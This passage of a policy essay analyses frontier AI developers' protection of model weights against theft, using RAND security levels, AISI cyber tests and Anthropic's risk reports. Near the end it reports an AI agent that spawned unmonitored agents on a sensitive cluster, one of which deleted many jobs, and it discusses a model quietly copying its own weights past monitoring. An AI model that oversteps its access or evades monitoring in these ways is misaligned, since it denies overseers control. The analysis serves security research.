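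RAND then gave the same challenges to agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each one in under an hour, and their operators gave them simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. The trial had tested 2025 chatbots that advised people, so it was already a poor guide to agents that do the work themselves when RAND published it in May 2026. Both tests show that amateurs have gained skill, but not that they could steal from an AI company, because the target systems were vulnerable and nobody was defending them.

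AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small company in 6 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model began with a foothold inside it. As of July, AISI noted that its ranges still lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. Those two things account for much of the difference in security between a leading developer and an ordinary small business.

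The newest range, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is harder because it has stronger security controls and no route that its builders deliberately left open. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what an attacker could do with the models when those safeguards are absent.

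This is strong evidence that AI can now supply expert labour for attacks on a network with real protections, but weaker evidence about weight theft. A developer at SL4 keeps the weights behind hardware that limits how much data can leave, and has staff watching for intruders. An attacker who controls most of the company's network may still need months to extract a complete copy.

### What attackers did with Claude

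Records of misuse show what attackers choose to do with AI, which tests cannot show. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic accepts that better detection may explain part of the rise.

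Most of these users wanted help preparing for an attack. 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move through a network after breaking in. Moving through the network matters most for weight theft, because a thief who has taken over one employee's laptop must still get from there to the weights. The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Activity that implies access to a victim's network became more common during the year.

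Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, so a developer can't safely dismiss a group because its members look unskilled. But the 832 accounts are not a random sample of attackers, because Anthropic chose banned accounts that it had enough detail about. The study therefore leaves out people Anthropic never caught and anyone running a different company's model. The scores also measure how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack would succeed.

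Anthropic's September report presents case studies of the most notable misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. The activist with stolen access worked alone, kept track of 42 targets and got inside at least 14. An espionage operator whom Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its tools whenever security products recognised them. Members of a criminal collective went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours.

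These cases support the claim about labour well. Anthropic also describes intent as the main remaining difference between state and criminal attackers, but the cases don't support that for weight theft. None of them shows a criminal group gaining legal cover or a state's power to intercept communications. The victims also included political parties, retailers and software suppliers, few of which would have defences like those of a leading AI developer.

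In a case that comes much closer, a Russian-speaking criminal actor attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. It obtained working access keys for several providers' models from one AI supplier, but it tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model and all failed. Being able to use a model is also less valuable to an attacker than having its weights. The failures are mildly reassuring about Anthropic's defences against attackers of that kind, but this is only one actor, and Anthropic can count only the attempts it noticed.

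It is less clear whether AI gives small groups a supply of previously unknown software flaws. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects the idea that AI is already producing attacks on such flaws at scale. Yet Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents searched for such flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded roughly ten non-state groups from the attackers it aimed to stop, because they could build attacks from unknown flaws. If students can do this with AI, many more groups meet that criterion, and a developer that kept the exclusion would leave out more attackers every year.

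### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too. AISI gave its engineers and security staff two weeks to search a version of its research platform for flaws using leading models, and they found and fixed several real problems. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. An AI developer can also test its defences with a new model before anyone outside has it.

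But defenders are slower to use what they have. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker faces no consequences if an agent breaks a victim's system, but a defender's agent that breaks its own company's system may stop the company from working. Martin also noted in September that patches had reached record numbers without a comparable rise in attacks.

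By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but it said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On this account, AI-assisted attacks mostly harm organisations that have neglected basic precautions. Security specialists quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) similarly argue that companies can manage most of the danger with familiar controls such as narrow permissions and monitoring. They were mainly discussing AI agents that escape from their developers, but the same controls also hinder human thieves.

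Extra AI labour helps attackers defeat some controls more than others. A cap on outgoing data delays a theft by the same amount whether the thief has ten agents or ten thousand. Isolated networks and two-person approval are similarly robust. Controls that rely on staff reading alerts are more fragile. *Offense at Scale*, from the AI security company Irregular, warns that growing numbers of alerts can overwhelm teams built around human analysts. SL4 relies more on hardware than SL3 does, so AI labour probably threatens an SL3 system sooner.

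Restricting access to the strongest models also helps. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models in the period its report covers, and the people it caught were using weaker ones. One gang that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude secretly gave its customers a different company's model.

This protection doesn't last long. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held. Kimi's weights became public in November, and it matched a closed model from June on three cyber ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Restricted access therefore gives a developer several months to prepare before attackers have equally capable tools, which nobody can take away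 once the weights are public.

### Two ways for a safety argument to go out of date

AI may move a named group up a tier. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals, so the same people may want to misuse the weights but become better able to steal them. Google's choice of SL2+ for known weapons, for example, assumes that the people the model helps are unlikely to mount an OC3 theft. If AI agents give a terrorist group the skills of ten professionals, that assumption fails, and the matching rule requires SL3.

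A system may also lose its rating without changing. RAND assigned each security measure to a level according to which attackers could use the technique it blocks. If a technique was infeasible for OC3 attackers in 2024 but AI has since made it feasible, RAND's method would now place the measure against it in SL3 instead of SL4. A company that meets only the 2024 list for SL3 would then have a gap in its protection, and an auditor who checked only that list would miss it.

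A syndicate with good AI agents has moved above OC3 if OC3 means a fixed level of ability. If it instead means ten professionals with a million dollars and the best tools of the day, the syndicate is still in OC3, but OC3 has become harder to stop. Either definition is acceptable as long as the whole safety argument uses the same one, so that the same change isn't counted twice.

The risk is the same under both descriptions. If AI raised the chance of theft under SL3 by the extremist group in the toy example from 5 to 15 per cent, the added risk would be 0.3 percentage points, three times what the developer could accept. A developer that reports only "SL3 against OC3" could leave its report unchanged despite this increase.

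AI labour would also help states by letting them run more OC4 operations. In the earlier example of a state attacking an SL4 developer, going from five standard operations to twenty would raise its chance of getting the weights from 23 to 64 per cent. A state might then get the model without making the theft a top priority.

### How often to check the match

An annual review is too slow. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, that models' software-engineering capability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI considers its own cyber estimates consistent with this. At that rate, capability grows about sevenfold in a year and 1.6-fold in three months. An attacker's chance of success won't rise in proportion, but a year-old judgement would rest on tools that are now far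 out of date. RAND's trial finished collecting data in January 2026, and by April ordinary agents could do what its participants could not.

A developer could reasonably check about every three months whether AI tools let weaker attackers reach higher tiers. It should also check whenever a clearly stronger hacking model appears, without waiting for an open-weight version, because criminals can steal access to closed models. At each check, it could attack its own systems using the best available model with safeguards removed, and see which protections still hold. It should then reconsider every group it had excluded as too unskilled to steal the weights.

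Some of the remedies take much longer than three months. A developer that learns in March that criminal groups have come close to OC4 can reduce the number of copies, tighten access or take the weights offline by June, but it can't install and test everything SL4 requires in that time. It therefore has to base its required tier on a forecast of what attackers will be able to do when the new protection is ready.

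## What developers' security excludes today

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If the report is right, neither company can count on stopping a state. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the results, and Faisal notes that Reuters could not independently verify its report.

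Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants them to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive material, all of which could slow their research. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and its expertise with them.

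Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND thanks her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 report, so she knows the scale well but is not an independent source on it.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

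### What a reviewer can tell from outside

A reviewer can show that a company falls short of a security level by finding only one serious gap, but showing that it meets the level requires checking every important route to the weights, and most of that evidence is inside the company. An assessment made without access to that evidence is therefore better evidence that a company lacks SL4 than that it has SL3.

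Anthropic's objection has some merit on whether its security is at SL3 or just below. RAND could have missed a control that Anthropic keeps secret, or a weakness that only staff know about. The objection does little to rebut the claim about states, because Anthropic has published much the same conclusion about itself.

Whether security reaches SL3 or falls just below it still matters to a safety argument. In the toy case, the extremist group's 5 per cent chance of theft under SL3 already reached the developer's limit of 0.1 percentage points of added risk. If "just below SL3" means a 10 per cent chance, the added risk is 0.2 points, and the argument works only if there is at most a 50 per cent chance that the group attempts the theft.

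EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models. Premise 4, that nobody dangerous will obtain the weights, concerns one set of weights. A company could keep an unreleased research model on a well-isolated cluster while serving an older model from many data centres, and a single rating would not show the difference. A developer claiming a higher level for one model has to show where every copy of that model is.

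### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic publishes the most detailed account of which attackers its security does not cover. Under its 2026 policy, it issues regular risk reports, the first in February and the second in August. The February *Risk Report* (2026) excludes the same attackers as the 2025 standard: states that target the company, the ten or so state-backed groups, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

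The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the weight-security appendix of the second report. Anthropic's protections still cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and still exclude sophisticated insiders and states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, currently stops the excluded attackers.

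A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so the admission is strong evidence about Anthropic's security. It is weaker evidence about its competitors, whose security Anthropic cannot inspect.

Both reports list the same ten controls. The last column below gives a judgement of whether each would obstruct an engineer who already has access to the weights.

| Control | What it does | Obstructs an engineer with access? |
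|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the copying of multi-terabyte weights and make it easier to notice | Yes |
| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve access to the weights | Yes, unless the colleague helps or is fooled |
| Approved software only | Employees' devices run nothing else | Partly; approved tools may be enough |
| Hardware security keys | Fake login pages cannot capture a usable login | No; the engineer has a key |
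| Approved devices only | Other machines cannot log in to systems that hold weights | No; the engineer has one |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Block the writing of weights to outside storage | Yes |
| Hourly login for privileged accounts | Stolen credentials soon expire | No |
| Separated networks | An intruder in one part cannot easily reach another | Partly; the job may require crossing |
| Central monitoring | Software looks for unusual activity across all systems | Yes, if the copying looks unusual |
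| Network location rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved places | No; the engineer works from an approved one |

Four of the ten controls make stolen logins less useful, which suits a company that expects attacks mainly from outside criminals. An engineer passes all four during normal work. The list therefore fits Anthropic's stated scope, and it suggests that limits on outgoing data and two-person approval provide much of the protection against insiders.

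It is hard to judge from outside how well developers' security works. In the August report, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and did not say which controls they applied to. The redaction is sensible, because a published caveat could help a thief. But readers cannot tell whether the caveats concern minor exceptions or the two controls that matter most.

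### Why Anthropic expects the problem to grow

Anthropic gives three reasons in the August appendix. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is uneven, which creates more places to attack. Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers become more capable than the systems meant to stop them. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive each time Anthropic closes another way to exploit its models, for example by checking customers more strictly or making it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers.

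That last reason links two parts of the safety argument that developers usually assess separately. Suppose better filters cut the risk through the developer's servers from 0.3 to 0.05 percentage points, but the attackers they block turn to theft, and the extremist group's chance of getting the weights rises from 5 to 10 per cent. With the group's uplift at 2 points, the total risk falls from 0.4 to 0.25 points. The filters are still worth having, but the added theft risk cancels two-fifths of their benefit, which a developer that measured only the filters would miss.

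Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in early April the company judged its exposure to be growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

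These changes improve security, and the default block on outgoing traffic should hinder nearly any thief. But the August report, which came after most of this work, excludes the same kinds of attacker as the February report. After months of company-wide work, Anthropic had stronger defences but was still not confident enough to claim protection against states or sophisticated insiders.

That is a reason to expect only modest benefits from the delay that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic will postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. EconoTimes reports that pretraining will start in January 2027 at the earliest.

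In six weeks a company can remove unnecessary accounts, test its limits on outgoing data and fix the problems it finds, but it cannot design new chips or rebuild a data centre. The delay also postpones when Anthropic will have a more valuable model to lose, but it does not protect the weights Anthropic already holds.

### What other developers disclose

The protections in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* resemble several items on Anthropic's list, but an outsider could not tell which RAND tier of attackers OpenAI can stop just from knowing that it meets its own "High" standard. Google's framework uses RAND's levels, but as recommendations for models that reach its thresholds, so recommending SL4 for a future model does not mean Google has SL4 now.

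*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, estimates that frontier AI companies are at roughly SL3. That agrees with the December reviews, but a single figure for the group doesn't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI is above or below it. A regulator comparing these companies would need each one to state which attackers it excludes, as Anthropic does.

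### Required and present security compared

The table shows the required levels derived earlier alongside the attackers that Anthropic excludes. It assumes that a developer fully meets SL3 against outsiders, which slightly overstates both companies' security if the reviews are right.

| Capability | Required level | Excluded attackers who matter | Support for premise 4 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons | SL3 | Staff with access; states whose copy might spread | Yes, with a stated exception for states and insiders |
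| Helping well-resourced teams make novel ones | SL4 | States with good hackers and few weapons scientists; the ten or so non-state groups | None |
| Cyber operations that help ordinary criminals | SL3 | Staff with access; states whose copy might spread | Yes, with the same exception |
| Cyber operations against hardened systems | SL4 | States | None |
| Speeding up AI research greatly | SL4 | Rival states and companies they back | None |
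| Automating AI research fully | SL5 | The strongest states | None |
| Acting against its developers' intentions | At least SL3, with limits on the model | Staff with access; states that might run the model carelessly | Partial |

"None" applies only once a model has the capability. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams produce novel weapons and was far from automating research. An argument that a model lacks a capability still holds if its weights are stolen, so Anthropic did not need SL4 to make it. However, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty", and if that judgement is wrong, its security cannot compensate for the mistake.

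Current security supports premise 4 without an exception only if attackers above OC3 and employees with access to the weights would not become much more dangerous by having them, and would not pass them to anyone who would. This condition holds for few of the severe harms on developers' lists. When a model makes novices dangerous in biology, insiders are always a possible threat, because most engineers are novices in that field.

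**Known weapons.** At today's security level, a deployment-specific argument is strongest for known weapons, because the outsiders whom the model would help most are terrorists and lone amateurs, and SL3 should stop most of them. The exception for states still carries risk. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of a state's copy leaking was enough to exceed the developer's limit. The developer has to argue that such a leak is unlikely, but has little evidence for that.

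In cyber operations, the leading companies' models already need stronger security than they have. OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold, which calls for SL4 under the matching rule, but the reviews put the company at SL3 or just below. In August, OpenAI promised stronger protection for the weights, so the gap may be smaller if the reviewers finished before those changes. However, going from SL3 to SL4 is a large improvement to make in a few months.

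According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters, while Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to invited users because of its ability in offensive cyber operations. Since everything that makes Fable 5 suitable for the public is in the software around it, someone who stole either model's weights would have Mythos 5 without any filters. Anthropic's security does not cover the states best able to use those weights.

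Recent work on encryption gives the strongest states another motive to steal weights. Faisal reports an NSA warning on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. US authorities added that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Some states already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a model that finds weaknesses in encryption would be useful even to an agency with excellent hackers. The discoveries may also be worth stealing, and a limit on outgoing data designed to stop the theft of terabytes would not stop a short description of one.

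No current developer could support premise 4 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, because the attackers who would gain most from stealing it are the ones developers' security does not aim to stop. A developer with such a model would need a different justification for proceeding.

**The model's own behaviour.** Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by its models. Blocking outgoing traffic by default should work against a model that tries to copy itself, whatever its reasons. Monitoring is less dependable. The blog post describes an incident in which an employee's AI agent started further agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of them, and Anthropic noticed because one deleted a large number of jobs. A model that quietly prepared to copy the weights might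 have left no such sign. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents.

### A safety conclusion that names its exceptions

For biological weapons, a developer might publish the conclusion of its safety argument like this:

> The model does not significantly raise the likelihood of a biological attack.

At SL3, the developer has not shown this. A version that it could defend is longer:

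> As of December 2026, the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of an attack with a known biological weapon, either through the developer's servers or through theft by criminals, terrorists or corporate spies working from outside. This conclusion assumes that the weights will not reach a would-be attacker through a state that targets the developer, through one of about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or through anyone with access to the systems that process the weights, including partners' staff. The developer has not shown that its security would stop any of these. The conclusion does not cover novel weapons, cyber operations or AI research. The developer will review it by March 2027.

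A critic can now dispute a specific assumption. Someone who expects a state's copy to leak within five years can reject the conclusion, and someone who trusts the company's staff can accept the part about insiders. The developer must also keep the promise about timing, because AI tools may soon let a group that its security covers today do what only an excluded group could do before.

In the opening summary of its February report, Anthropic rates the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, and lists controls against weight theft among the reasons. It lists the attackers those controls exclude in an appendix about ninety pages later. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the exclusions, but an official who reads only the summary could easily think the controls cover every attacker. Adding a sentence about the exclusions to the summary would prevent that.

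### What would confirm a level

An ordinary security audit can confirm part of what an outsider needs to know. Anthropic wrote in February that it tries to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an independent auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The two ISO standards set requirements for managing information security and AI. An auditor could confirm, for example, that privileged accounts had to log in again every hour. But a company can pass all three without showing that it could stop ten professionals with a million dollars from stealing its weights, so an auditor confirming SL3 must also check against RAND's benchmark.

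Checks over a long period are valuable because companies can fail to notice that their own controls are off. From May 2025 to April 2026, people at outside firms who rate Claude's answers used the models without the filters that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. This failure involved filters rather than weight security, but a limit on outgoing data could also stop working unnoticed. An auditor who regularly sent a forbidden test request, or tried to move a large dummy file, would soon notice either failure.

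Attack exercises test more directly whether a developer meets the goal of a security level. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports. They were working under a programme for finding flaws, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Three people is a much smaller team than SL3 should withstand. But breaking into a company does not necessarily give access to its weights, so the break-in does not show which security level OpenAI meets. A better test would let such a team continue from its initial access and try to copy a decoy file as large as the model.

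If a team of OC3 strength reached the weights in one of these exercises, that would cast serious doubt on a claim of SL3. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the team may have been unlucky. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of success is below 5 per cent, a developer would need 59 independent attempts, all of them failures. At RAND's ceiling of $1 million for an OC3 operation, those attempts could cost $59 million.

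Testing layers separately takes fewer attempts than testing them together. If each of two layers stops all 14 attacks tried against it, the developer can be fairly confident that each lets through fewer than one attack in five. If the layers fail independently, fewer than one attack in 25 would get through both. The developer needs to test that independence too, because an attacker with one administrator's account might get through both layers.

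Assessors also need access, and two METR projects show how much difference it makes. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It did neither, and their conclusions stayed the same. Such reviewers can find flaws in a company's reasoning but cannot check its facts. Earlier in the year, someone from METR had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its models and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Neither project assessed weight security, but the same contrast would apply to an assessment that did.

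To give a credible SL3 rating, assessors would need the unredacted caveats, permission to attack working systems, and access to the data centres of both the developer and its partners. The developer could remove technical details from the published version but should have no power over the rating. The public could then learn the level, the date, the sites and models the rating covers, and the attackers it excludes, none of which would help a thief much.

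SL4 would be harder to confirm. A private testing firm can hire good hackers, but it cannot legally bribe a developer's staff, intercept their communications or draw on a state's stock of undisclosed software flaws. To show that it can stop standard state operations, a developer would need testers from an intelligence agency, or at least a classified account of what such an operation involves. Without either, outsiders could check whether the developer has installed the measures on RAND's SL4 list, but would have little evidence that those measures stop a state.
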